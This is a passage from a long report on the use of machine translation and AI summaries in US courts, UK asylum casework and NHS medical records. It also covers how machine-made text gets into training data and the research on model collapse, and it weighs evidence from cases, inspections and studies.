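| Explaining rights or procedures, or holding long conversations | Never | A wrong hearing date, for example, could lead to an arrest or a lost case |
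| Translating forms, instructions or transcripts | As a first draft only | A professional legal translator can correct it |
| Giving directions to the toilets or the self-help centre | Acceptable | An error does little harm |
| Making referrals or finding out roughly what someone needs | Acceptable | Staff can then arrange an interpreter |

Even directions can have legal consequences, since someone who goes to the wrong courtroom may miss a hearing, so the guide recommends extra care with them. It says courts should obtain informed consent before using machine translation for conversations in person, with an explanation translated by a professional. It also recommends a complaints procedure and a record of the software's input and output for investigating complaints.

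Staff also have to recognise when a simple conversation has become complicated, which is difficult when they depend on the app to understand it. The clerk who read about an IUD did not know that the conversation was about a criminal case and someone's immigration papers. In a pilot that the Center's staff observed, a translation tool repeatedly translated "court" as a place to play sports. This confused visitors, and the court's staff did not understand why because they couldn't read the translations.

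Only one of the 11 states that answered the Center's survey reported any machine translation in its courts, and that was for English captions, which are not translation in the usual sense. Many California courts were using their app at the time, so either California did not answer or its answer left out the app.

### Orange County and Ohio

Orange County, California, has built a system called the Court Application for Translation to translate court information and documents. Staff at the county's superior court started with Spanish and Vietnamese, the two languages most in demand, and customised Microsoft's Azure translation software to handle legal terms. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation*, the court hired certified translators and interpreters to check quality, tracked errors and put disclaimers on translated documents.

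The State Justice Institute's *Navigating AI in Court Translation* reports that the system improved accuracy, reduced costs and sped up cases. Neither account gives an error rate, the number of documents tested or the time reviewers spend on each one, so the size of these improvements is hard to judge. The design is still safer than an app at a counter, because a reviewer can correct a document before anyone relies on it, while the clerk and the visitor act on a spoken translation before anyone can review it.

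The system does not solve the court's shortage of interpreters. Legal-aid groups point out that the court tells people in small claims cases on its website that they are responsible for finding an interpreter, and that they can ask a friend or relative. Someone could receive a carefully reviewed form in Vietnamese but still have to rely on a relative to interpret at the hearing.

Ohio has made a similar distinction binding. In May 2025, its Supreme Court proposed allowing AI for some translation and basic interpreting, and news reports suggested that AI might soon interpret in the state's courts. The final rules, in force since November 13, 2025, prohibit AI interpreting in legal proceedings, according to Court News Ohio's *Supreme Court Adopts Changes to Court Interpreter Rules* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Ohio Justices Allow Courts to Use AI for Some Interpretations* (2025) reports that this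 ban also covers captions, and that courts may not use AI to translate legal forms, orders or probation conditions.

A proposal quoted by the American Translators Association would allow AI translation for uses such as signs, websites and chatbots, with clear disclosure and with human review when possible. A chatbot is harder to confine to general information than a sign, because a visitor who asks about opening hours may next ask how to contest an eviction.

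Ohio also tried to increase its supply of human interpreters by changing the passing scores and making a lower level of qualification permanent. This may give more litigants an interpreter, but some could be less skilled.

### The federal change in 2025

While Ohio was restricting AI interpreting, the federal government grew more open to machine translation. In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 executive order directing federal agencies to make their services accessible to people with limited English. That July, the Justice Department encouraged agencies to consider responsible uses of AI and machine translation. Its older guidance, which Spulak quotes, had strongly discouraged machine translation without human review "even if a disclaimer is added".

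After the change, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act still bars state courts that receive federal money from discriminating by national origin. For decades, federal guidance had interpreted this as a duty to give people meaningful access in a language they understand. Courts also have duties under state law and the constitutional right to a fair hearing. But a court that replaces an interpreter with an app may now have less reason to expect federal officials to object.

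Federal advice is inconsistent, though. The legal-aid groups cite a federal purchasing guide from December 2025 that says agencies should not use machine translation without qualified human review. In May 2026, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights also called for human reviewers whenever agencies use AI translation.

### When there is no interpreter

A translation app can be better than speaking to someone in a language they don't understand. In *State v. Arce* (2025), the Ohio Court of Appeals considered a traffic stop in which a Spanish-speaking driver repeatedly held out his phone so that someone could interpret. The detective refused and asked in English, "You're good if we look?" When the driver said "Excuse me?", she told him he was okay with a search, and he shrugged and said "No problem." The court upheld the exclusion of the evidence.

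Even a mediocre app might have made that question clearer. But the detective found a telephone interpreter later in the stop, when she wanted to read the driver his rights, and she could have done so before the search. The driver's contact was another option, although the detective had no way to know how well that person would interpret.

The case for using a translation app is much stronger in an emergency. If someone is bleeding and no interpreter is available, waiting may be more dangerous than a translation error, and the answers are often easy to check by pointing. Federal advice from 2022, cited by Spulak, suggests using machine translation to get the gist when nothing else is available, followed by a proper translation of the original. But police seeking consent to a drug search can usually wait for an interpreter, and a later translation cannot undo the search.

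Banning apps doesn't necessarily give people an interpreter. In Yuba County, California, staff gave a Dari-speaking domestic violence survivor a restraining order application in English and told her to fill it in with Google Translate. In Pasadena, self-help staff turned people away when no bilingual colleague was available instead of calling a telephone interpreter. The legal-aid groups also describe a Los Angeles judge who ruled in an eviction case without waiting for the tenant's interpreter. A reviewed translation app could help some of these people explain what they need, but the court should still get them an interpreter.

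### Errors by human interpreters

Human interpreters also make mistakes. One trial in the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia, involved more than 200 interpreting errors, so a court can't treat an interpreter's English as a perfect record of what a witness said. This total can't be compared directly with an app's accuracy rate, because a long trial contains thousands of sentences and some errors matter far more than others.

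Police officers and official forms can mistranslate "search" in the same way as Google Translate. In a 2016 case that the Eighth Circuit discusses, an officer asked in Spanish, "¿Puedo buscar su coche?", using the same verb as the app in Kansas. The judges upheld the search because the driver's car was right there, so the officer clearly wasn't asking to find it. In another case, cited by the Sixth Circuit, a consent form mistranslated "search", but the judges still found the consent valid.

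Professionals can disagree about a single word. In the Kansas case, one interpreter translated Cruz-Zamora's "¿Cómo?" as "How?", while Gardner said it could also mean "What?" or "What do you mean?" Gardner's alternatives make his confusion much clearer. The court could consider both interpretations because it had a recording of the Spanish.

Many California courts now use remote interpreters, who tire faster and often work with poor audio. Some judges insist on simultaneous interpreting to save time, even when the equipment isn't suited to it. According to the legal-aid groups, people who depend on phone interpreters report that the connection often drops during a hearing and that they can't interrupt to tell the judge.

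## Machine translation and AI summaries in asylum cases

People fleeing persecution often have no documents or witnesses to prove what happened, so their own account may be the main evidence for their asylum claim. Officials test it partly by comparing the versions an applicant may give in an interview, on a written form and in court. If the versions differ, they may conclude that the applicant is lying.

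A translation error can create such a difference, and neither an applicant who can't read English nor an official who can't read the original will notice it.

### An "I" that became "we"

A US court rejected the asylum claim of a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan because her written application didn't match her interviews. In the interviews she said she had gone through an event alone, but the application seemed to mention other people. Uma Mirkhail, a translator who reviewed the documents in 2020, found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we" in the woman's statement. Mirkhail described the case in Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023).

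The judge had two English texts that contradicted each other and no indication that the Pashto was consistent. "We" is also common in accounts of fleeing a country, so nothing in the sentence would have prompted anyone to check it. A Pashto reader could have settled the question in minutes by looking at the original.

Mirkhail worked with the woman and read the documents herself, which makes her a good source for the error. But the article doesn't name the woman, the court or the translation tool. It also doesn't quote the Pashto sentence or the ruling, so readers can't check whether the original was ambiguous or whether the judge had other reasons for the decision. The final outcome of the case isn't given either.

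### Carlos and other cases from 2023

An asylum seeker given the pseudonym Carlos fled gang activity in Brazil and spent six months in immigration detention in California. He speaks Brazilian Portuguese and can't read or write. To fill in his asylum papers, he spoke into a tablet's voice recorder and used an app to translate his words. In 2023 his translator, Samara Zuza, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that the form sent to the court had the wrong names for his city and state and that sentences were "reversed".

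Zuza thinks these errors are why his first attempts to get out of detention were rejected. He left in May 2020, after the two had started working together, and by 2023 he was living in Massachusetts and applying for US residency. Both of them spoke to the reporter, so the evidence that the papers were full of errors is fairly strong. The evidence that the errors kept him in detention is weaker, because it is Zuza's opinion and the article doesn't quote the officials' reasons.

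There is plenty of Portuguese training data, so a shortage of it probably doesn't explain what happened. Carlos had to rely on speech recognition as well as translation, and he could not have checked the transcript even in Portuguese. A better app would have made fewer mistakes, but he still could not have found the ones it made.

Zuza and Mirkhail both work with Respond Crisis Translation, a network of translators who help migrants. Its founder, Ariel Koren, who used to work for Google Translate, and other members reported several more kinds of error that year:

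- Apps translated people's names as months. The article gives no example, but the Spanish name Julio, for instance, is also the word for July.
- Translations gave the wrong time frame for events.
- Lawyers missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse because their app kept breaking down and they ran out of time.
- Tools could not translate some Dari words for relatives, or some military ranks. A rank can be vital to the claim of an Afghan soldier who fought on the American side.

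These reports come from people with direct experience of asylum cases, but include no documents that others could use to check them. The translators are also more likely to see cases that go wrong, because applicants whose app worked well have less reason to ask them for help.

### The 40% estimate

Koren told Context that one of the group's translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. Muhammed Yaseen, a member of the group's Afghan team, gave Rest of World a different version of the figure, saying he would expect at least 40% of asylum decisions to be incorrect if "we rely on machines".

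The first is an estimate about past cases and the second is a prediction. Neither article makes clear whether both come from Yaseen. If they do, one of the reporters may have misunderstood him. In either version, 40% is one translator's impression rather than a count. A "problem" may also mean a misspelled name that somebody corrected the next day rather than a wrong decision.

Nobody outside the US government seems to know how much its immigration agencies use machine translation. ProPublica reported in 2019 that officials had instructions to use Google Translate when vetting refugees' social media posts. The Justice Department and Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not answer Context's questions. Stricter rules for agencies would not have helped Carlos, who used a translation app himself because he had no interpreter. Google told Context that it tests every language in Google Translate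 to a high standard and that the tool is free.

### Speech recognition in Pashto

About 60 to 80 million people speak Pashto as their first language, but speech recognition for it is still poor. In *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto*, Rahman (2026) tested ten general models, including seven sizes of OpenAI's Whisper, and five models that developers had trained further on Pashto. The table gives their word error rates on two sets of recordings of sentences read aloud.

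| Model | Recorded in controlled conditions | Recorded by volunteers on their own devices |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 89.8% | 95.4% |
| MMS-1B | 43.8% | 62.3% |
| OmniASR-CTC-300M | 48.0% | 45.1% |
| SeamlessM4T-v2-large | 44.0% | 39.7% |
| Best of the five models with extra Pashto training | 35.1% | 32.5% |

Whisper produced almost no Pashto. The Pashto alphabet has letters that Arabic, Dari and Urdu lack, and on the controlled recordings, those letters appeared in fewer than 1% of the transcripts from Whisper's large-v3 model. A caseworker who doesn't know these languages could easily mistake the output for Pashto.

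An asylum interview would be harder than these tests, because the applicant isn't reading aloud. Rahman estimates, from the usual difference in comparable languages, that a model with an error rate of 35% on read speech would get 46% to 64% of words wrong in spontaneous speech. This fits a measurement cited in *Pashto Common Voice* (2026), in which a model had an error rate of 47.3% on naturally occurring speech, and 41.2% after a little extra training. The best English systems now have error rates of 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech.

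Agencies choosing Pashto software also have reason to distrust the advertised error rates. The developer of one model reported an error rate of 14%, but Rahman measured 35% on one set of recordings and 59% on the other. A second model's published rate of 13.96% was apparently the share of wrong characters, not words, and its word error rate was 35.4%. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) tested that model again in May on 200 recordings and reported a rate of 34.6%.

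All the models in these tests are ones that anyone can download. The companies' own paid services may do better.

### Translating refugees' languages

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested four openly available translation systems and language models on texts about COVID-19 in 30 languages. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. As a rule of thumb, they treat scores below 20 as a substantial loss of information and scores above 35 as generally understandable. Several systems scored below 15 when translating from English into Dari or into Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia.

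Translation into English was consistently better than translation out of it. This helps with an applicant's written statement, but questions, instructions and refusal letters must be translated from English. An applicant who receives a garbled question may give an answer that seems to contradict an earlier one, even if the answer is translated perfectly.

The study also found that a fluent translation can change how urgent a situation sounds. People who read the same emergency in different languages agreed on how urgent it was, while a language model's ratings of one scenario ranged from "not urgent" to "critical" depending on the language. Asylum officials judge how serious a threat is, so such errors could matter even when every fact is translated correctly.

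The researchers ran these tests in June and October 2025, using models that a small charity could run on its own computers. One was the smallest version of Llama 3.2, which officially supports only eight languages. The results are weak evidence of how well the best commercial systems perform.

Commercial models translate very well into some low-resource languages and fail in others. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) had people rate translations from English into two West African languages on a scale up to 5. Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers, scored 4.0 to 4.5, while Fongbe, spoken mainly in Benin, scored 1.0 to 2.2. GPT-4o did best in Hausa and Gemini in Fongbe, so an agency can't choose one model for all languages based on its results in a single language.

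The evidence on Haitian Creole is less direct. In *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026), most of the small and medium-sized open models tested on writing short stories struggled to produce more than a few coherent sentences. A model that can't write a language can't translate into it, although it may understand the language well enough to translate from it.

Together, these studies suggest that the gap has narrowed a great deal for Hausa but much less for Fongbe or spoken Pashto. None tested the strongest models of late 2026 on Pashto, Dari or Haitian Creole, and none used asylum statements, which contain more names, dates and family relationships than a text about COVID-19.

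### The Home Office's interview summaries

Even when an asylum interview is translated correctly, the person deciding the claim may learn what was said partly from an AI summary. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation that condenses interview transcripts, which can be more than 50 pages long. The ministry's public documents refer only to "a Large Language Model". *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in applicants' home countries.

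The Home Office tried the summaries in two eight-week pilots, in May and June 2024 and again in September and October. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports the main results.

| Question | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster did caseworkers review a transcript? | 23 minutes (32%) | Caseworkers' own logs of 334 cases with the tool and 95 without |
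| How many summaries were inaccurate or incomplete? | 9% | Specialists checked every summary |
| Did the summary help users understand the case quickly? | 77% said yes | 26 survey replies |
| Did it contain the right amount of information? | 42% said yes | 26 survey replies |
| How many users were not fully confident in it? | 23% | 26 survey replies |

The survey went to 60 caseworkers and 26 replied, so the 23% figure represents six people. Those who liked or disliked the tool most may have been the most likely to reply.

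The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. But specialists had removed the faulty 9% of summaries before any caseworker saw them, so the pilot did not test how faulty summaries affect decisions.

The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker might have to search 50 pages to check a single date, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result.

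### Checks since the rollout

The policy search tool went to all caseworkers in July 2025, and the summaries followed in April 2026. Specialists no longer check every summary. Between April and July 2026 they checked 203, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. A second review looked at 56 that had failed or needed another look, and 30 of them failed, which is 15% of the original 203.

Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9%, as Open Rights Group emphasised when it published them, but the reviewers in the pilot and after the rollout used different standards. In the pilot, a summary could fail because information was missing. After the rollout, a summary failed if the reviewer considered it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gave it a low score for consistency, according to a Home Office reply quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth,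 2026). Reviewers also scored whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a summary could not fail because of a bad score on that question.

A short, accurate summary that left out one threat or one arrest could pass the new standard, though a reviewer might still call a summary useless if it had a large gap. Doctors' experience with AI scribes suggests that small omissions are the hardest errors to notice, so the standard is weakest for the errors that caseworkers most need help finding.

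The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports Open Rights Group's calculation that specialists checked only about 0.3% of cases. The calculation uses an estimate of 70,000 cases in four months because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. If some cases were counted more than once because they stayed open for several months, the true share would be higher.

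Checking only a small share of the summaries has little effect on how precisely the error rate can be estimated. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the true first-review failure rate was probably between 17% and 28%, whether the tool had written 10,000 summaries or 70,000. The bigger problem is that nearly all the faulty summaries now reach a caseworker, whereas in the pilot the ones the specialists caught did not.

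Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a feedback inbox. Illingworth found that the inbox received seven reports in four months. Given the summaries' failure rates, caseworkers must be either missing most of the faulty ones or not reporting them.

Quality control of the policy search tool has weakened. In April 2026 the minister, Alex Norris, told Parliament that specialists were still testing it. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped. The borders inspector had meanwhile found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied" (Tuckett, 2026, *An inspection of asylum casework*).

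### What applicants know about the summaries

The Home Office does not tell applicants that it uses AI on their claims. Norris (2026, *Asylum*) told Parliament in April that "no process and/or tooling details are currently released to asylum claimants" and that AI had not changed this. Turley confirmed in August that applicants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI.

Illingworth points out that applicants can correct the record of their interview but can't see the summary, so the person most likely to notice a missing fact can't check it. Some patients who contacted Healthwatch England had found errors in AI notes that their doctors missed, and applicants could do the same with summaries. The Home Office would have to translate the summary first, which takes time and could add errors, but many applicants have a lawyer who could read it in English.

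The ministry relies on caseworkers instead. Norris said in another answer on the same day that they must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nobody requires caseworkers to verify the summary against the transcript. Both accounts can be true. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript after the summary can still overlook a detail, because the summary has already given them an idea of what the case is about. AI drafts primed people in a similar way in the York experiments.

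Illingworth sees a contradiction in the government's position, because caseworkers saved the 23 minutes on reviewing transcripts, which they are supposed to read in full anyway. They could have read everything and still saved time, since a good summary can make a long document quicker to read, as an abstract does for a scientific paper. But some may have skimmed or skipped passages. The pilot can't show which happened because it relied on caseworkers' own time logs.

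The transcript can also be wrong, because most applicants speak through an interpreter. If the interpreter says "we" for "I", the error will appear in the English transcript and in any accurate summary of it. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that summarising interviews with people whose first language isn't English adds to the risk of misinterpretation. The pilot's specialists could compare a summary with the transcript, but the evaluation doesn't mention any comparison with what the applicant said in their own language.

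### The case for the tool

The Home Office has good reasons to want faster casework. At the end of 2023, 97,787 cases were waiting for an initial decision, and applicants can't settle or plan their lives while they wait. The number fell below 50,000 in November 2025, before the Home Office rolled out the AI summaries, but the appeals backlog grew as officials made more decisions. In the pilots, the two AI tools together saved about an hour per case.

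Staff turnover strengthens the argument. According to Tuckett, 882 decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42%, and decision-makers typically stayed in the job for about 11 months. When one leaves, a colleague may have to take over a case using the transcript of an interview they didn't attend. The summary was designed partly to help caseworkers get to know a case or return to one.

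Caseworkers also made many mistakes without AI summaries. Inspectors calculated that 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, while the Home Office's own figure was 62%. By the inspectors' count, 6% were both unsatisfactory and probably wrong. These percentages measure whole decisions, so they can't be compared with the share of faulty summaries, but they show that caseworkers reading alone don't set a very high standard.

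Some of those mistakes began in the interview. The Home Office had set a two-hour target for interviews, which more than three quarters of the decision-makers surveyed said was too short. Inspectors found that some interviewers asked applicants to limit their answers or did not explore important facts, so a summary of those interviews could not include the missing information.

Summaries in the same format might make decisions more consistent, but the pilots did not test whether two caseworkers with the same summary would reach the same decision. The pilots also had too few cases to test for different outcomes across all groups of applicants. The Home Office found no significant difference for the most common nationality, but this is only weak evidence that the same is true for speakers of rarer languages.

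The ministry's strongest safeguard is that a trained person makes every decision. How well this works depends on how much time that person has. In the inspectors' survey of July 2025, 84% of decision-makers said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% said they prioritised quality. A caseworker who is behind on a target has a reason to trust the summary and skim the transcript.

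Withdrawing the approved tools might not keep AI out of asylum decisions. In the same survey, 15% of decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones, and inspectors found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. With an official tool, the Home Office can at least keep logs and check samples.

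So far, the promised speed isn't visible in the overall figures. Open Rights Group found that the average number of initial decisions per month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Staffing, priorities and the mix of cases also affect these numbers, so they don't prove that the summaries slowed anyone down. But saving 23 minutes of reading can't shorten the delay much, because most of it is waiting time.

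The borders inspector is considering an investigation of the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. These evaluations would be useful only if they counted omissions as failures and included summaries that no specialist had screened. A second interpreter could also compare the summary with a recording of what the applicant said in a sample of cases.

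## How errors spread through records and into training data

A healthy London man in his mid-20s received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes. His medical record wrongly listed him as diabetic. Nolan (2025) reported in the Fortune article *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that an AI-written summary had apparently led to the invitation.

### How the false diagnosis got into the record

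The summary came from Annie, a tool that Anima Health sells to GP practices. Annie summarises incoming documents, such as hospital letters, and suggests codes for the patient's file. It was working from a document here, so the error did not begin with a misheard word, but once in the file the error could spread in the same way as one from an AI scribe.

The false entry dated from around the time the man went to hospital with severe tonsillitis. It omitted the tonsillitis and described chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". It also listed type 2 diabetes and several drugs with doses. The document had supposedly come from "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, Health City. These details look like placeholder text, so the model may have made up a sample letter instead of summarising a real one, but nobody has published an explanation.

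Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, told Nolan that a member of staff had noticed the mistakes and started to correct them, but was distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this "a one-off case of human error" and said that a person reviews every document before the practice files it. Anima did not respond to Nolan's questions. Another NHS employee thought such slips were "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

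The reviewer caught the error, but the software then let someone file the uncorrected draft. A more careful reader would not have prevented this.

The man discovered the entry partly by luck. He already had a blood test booked for the day after he opened the letter, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through his history with him. When he obtained his full records, he found the entry labelled "generated by Annie AI". An older patient with several illnesses might not have noticed one more diagnosis. The invitation did little harm, but a doctor treating him in an emergency could have relied on the recorded diagnosis of heart disease or the list of drugs.

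### Codes, copies and new summaries

GP software stores diagnoses as standard codes, which let a computer find every patient due for a particular check. A wrong code can therefore trigger a letter without anyone reading the note. A diabetes code would explain the man's invitation, although Noble did not confirm that the practice had added one.

Doctors and nurses also copy old notes into new ones, a practice known as copying forward. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) measured duplicate text in 104 million notes about nearly two million patients. The notes came from Penn Medicine, a US hospital group, and dated from 2015 to 2020, before AI scribes were common. The researchers counted text as duplicated if a run of at least ten words had already appeared in the same patient's record.

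By this measure, 50.1% of the words were duplicates. The share rose from 33% in notes from 2015 to 54% in those from 2020. Nearly half of the duplicated text came from a note by a different author, so the person copying it had often not made the original observation. Steinkamp and colleagues warn of "viral copies of errata" that spread until nobody can correct them all. They did not count how many of the copied passages were wrong, and results from one hospital group may not apply elsewhere.

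Copying is often a sensible way to keep important information visible. At Penn Medicine, a doctor seeing ten patients in a day would have about 85 pages of notes to read, so a fact that appears only in an old note is easy to miss. The researchers therefore advise against simply banning copying. They would prefer a shared document that staff update, with a history of changes, so that one correction would fix a mistake for everyone.

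Referrals carry errors to other institutions. A GP's referral letter usually lists the patient's diagnoses and drugs, and the hospital keeps its own copy, which does not change when the GP corrects the original record. If the hospital repeats a false diagnosis in its reply, the two institutions appear to agree, although both are relying on the same entry.

AI summaries can also spread errors. The scribe company Abridge says that a good note requires the transcript and "any relevant information" from the patient's existing record. This can prevent mistakes, because a scribe that has the patient's drug list is less likely to confuse similar drug names. But it can also bring an old error into the note for a visit where nobody mentioned it. The new note may use different words, so staff who search for the original sentence will not find it.

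Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the US hospital group Providence, described a case in The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025). Someone had accidentally recorded a positive cancer test as negative. An AI tool then read the error in the notes and kept "propagating it, and making decisions off that bad data". Shah did not name the tool or explain what happened to the patient.

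Errors that people make without AI can also do serious damage. *Quarter of patients 'have found errors in their medical records'* (Campbell, 2025) reports that some patients in Healthwatch England's 2025 survey about errors in medical records said they had been refused care or given drugs they did not need.

A false diagnosis becomes more convincing each time someone copies it. A mistranslated asylum statement, however, can do the most harm when it contradicts the applicant's other, correct accounts, as happened to the Afghan woman whose "I" was translated as "we".

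### When nobody can check the recording

The false diabetes diagnosis was fairly easy to disprove because the man's other records contradicted it and a blood test can show whether someone has diabetes. If an AI scribe had instead wrongly written that he drank heavily or had stopped taking a medicine, no test could show what he had told the doctor. The best evidence would be a recording of the consultation.

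If the clinic or the vendor has deleted the recording of a visit, the patient can only dispute the note from memory. A year later, the doctor may not remember the visit and will probably consult the disputed note. An error that someone could have corrected in a minute then stays in the record unless the doctor is willing to take the patient's word.

Keeping the transcript helps only with errors that arose after transcription. Nabla, which told reporters it erased its audio, has defended its tool by saying that it trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of hand-annotated medical consultations, and that a second layer of software extracts the relevant information from the transcript before anything enters the patient's record. These steps may well make errors rarer. But if the speech recogniser adds a drug that nobody mentioned and the software copies it into the note, the transcript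 and the note will agree, and only the audio could show that both are wrong.

Privacy is a good reason to delete recordings. A consultation may cover abuse, addiction or sexual health, and a stolen recording reveals more than a short note. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state lawmaker, told Burke and Schellmann that she had refused to sign a form allowing a health network to give technology companies the audio of her child's appointment.

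A clinic could reduce both risks by keeping the audio, under its own control, until the patient has had time to read the note. Patients would have to know when the audio will be deleted. Healthwatch England recommends that services tell people how long they will keep the data and whom to contact about errors.

### Machine-made text in training data

Developers train AI on large collections of text and audio, some of which earlier AI systems produced. To build Whisper, OpenAI collected 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet and found that many of the transcripts came from other speech recognition software (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*).

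Whisper's developers tried to remove machine-made transcripts from its training data because research on translation systems had shown that mixing human and machine-made data could significantly reduce quality. They did not report testing how much these transcripts would have harmed Whisper. They filtered out transcripts with signs of machine origin, such as text entirely in capitals or without any commas. After training a first model, they inspected the sources on which it made the most errors and found machine-made captions that the filters had missed.

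*Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection* (2026) describes Whisper's filtering as minor and says the effect of filtering such large collections is largely unexplored. Filtering out machine-made transcripts has probably become harder since 2022, because newer software produces punctuation and capitals that look human.

Conventions in training data can also cause errors in transcripts. Early versions of Whisper inserted speakers' names that were almost always wrong, because many of the online transcripts used to train them included names that nobody had said aloud. Radford and colleagues corrected this by briefly training the models on transcripts without speaker names.

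Machine translation has affected the web in many languages. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, matched sentences with their translations in 90 languages, using web pages collected between December 2017 and February 2020. Of the 6.4 billion sentences they found with at least one translation, 57% belonged to groups covering three or more languages. That is a share of translated sentences, not of the whole web, and only 9.4% of all English sentences had a translation.

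Thompson and colleagues inferred which translations came from machines. Sentences that existed in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic quality scale than those in only two, which suggests that software had translated them in bulk. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the least data existed in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten languages with the most data. The researchers concluded that machine translation produced most of the translated text in low-resource languages, and a large share of all web text in those languages.

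The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because the quality test covered only English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. The data is also more than six years old, and since then translation software has improved a great deal and people have had more time to publish its output.

Much of the text in many languages came from low-quality articles, such as tips for new boat owners. A model trained on such pages learns bad grammar and very little of the vocabulary of arrest, injury or family relationships that an asylum interview requires.

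Developers often use Wikipedia to train and test models in many languages. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) cites earlier research showing that some of the smaller editions contain machine-translated text that native speakers cannot understand. In September 2025, MF-W (2025), a Wikimedia contributor, concluded that the Greenlandic edition should close. Most of its articles were short or unintelligible, and translation tools had often produced nonsense. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to keep deleting such text.

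Huang et al. (2026) estimated in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* that language models had affected Wikipedia articles by about 1% in certain categories. They also warn that translation models may score too high if AI text enters the Wikipedia pages used to test them. Those scores could then mislead a court or asylum agency that chooses software by its test results.

### Model collapse

If each new model learns mainly from the output of the previous one, rare information can disappear. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. An invented example with medical notes shows how it starts:

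1. A developer trains a model on 1,000 notes by doctors, one of which mentions a rare disease.
2. The model writes 1,000 new notes. Even if it mentions the disease at exactly the right rate of one in 1,000, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of the new notes will contain it.
3. The developer discards the doctors' notes and trains a second model on the new ones. If the disease is missing from them, the second model cannot learn about it from this data.
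4. The second model writes the next 1,000 notes, and the process repeats. By the fourth set of AI-written notes, the chance that the disease has disappeared is about 69%.

Chance alone causes the loss in this example. Real models also make errors, which the next model learns, and they often produce common phrases more than people do. Rare cases disappear first, and later the output becomes repetitive and is little like the original data.

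Critics have questioned the assumption in the third step because developers rarely discard their original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that models collapsed when each new set of AI output replaced the old data, but not when it was added to the original data. In the example above, the one doctor's note about the disease would stay in the training data each time.

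*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) develops theoretical guarantees for this kind of mixed training and includes an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Across 50 rounds, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of real text and text generated by the previous round's model.

An archive of human-written notes only partly solves the problem in medicine. Notes from 2020 contain nothing about a drug approved in 2026, so a developer who wants a model to learn about that drug needs new notes, and AI may have drafted many of them.

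### Training medical AI on AI-written notes

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested model collapse on medical text in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained GPT-2 on 216,307 chest X-ray reports by radiologists and had it write new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 only on the AI-written reports, and repeated the process until they had four generations of models trained without the radiologists' reports.

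The number of different words in the output fell from 12,078 to about 200. By the fourth generation, mentions of masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the reports the researchers sampled.

In a second experiment, each model wrote reports from real X-rays but was trained on the previous model's reports. The share of reports that gave the all-clear despite a critical finding rose from 13% to 40%. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the models became more dangerous mainly because they left out more real findings. However, some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. The last model supposedly classified 95% of the images as normal and also reported a collapsed lung in 95% of them.

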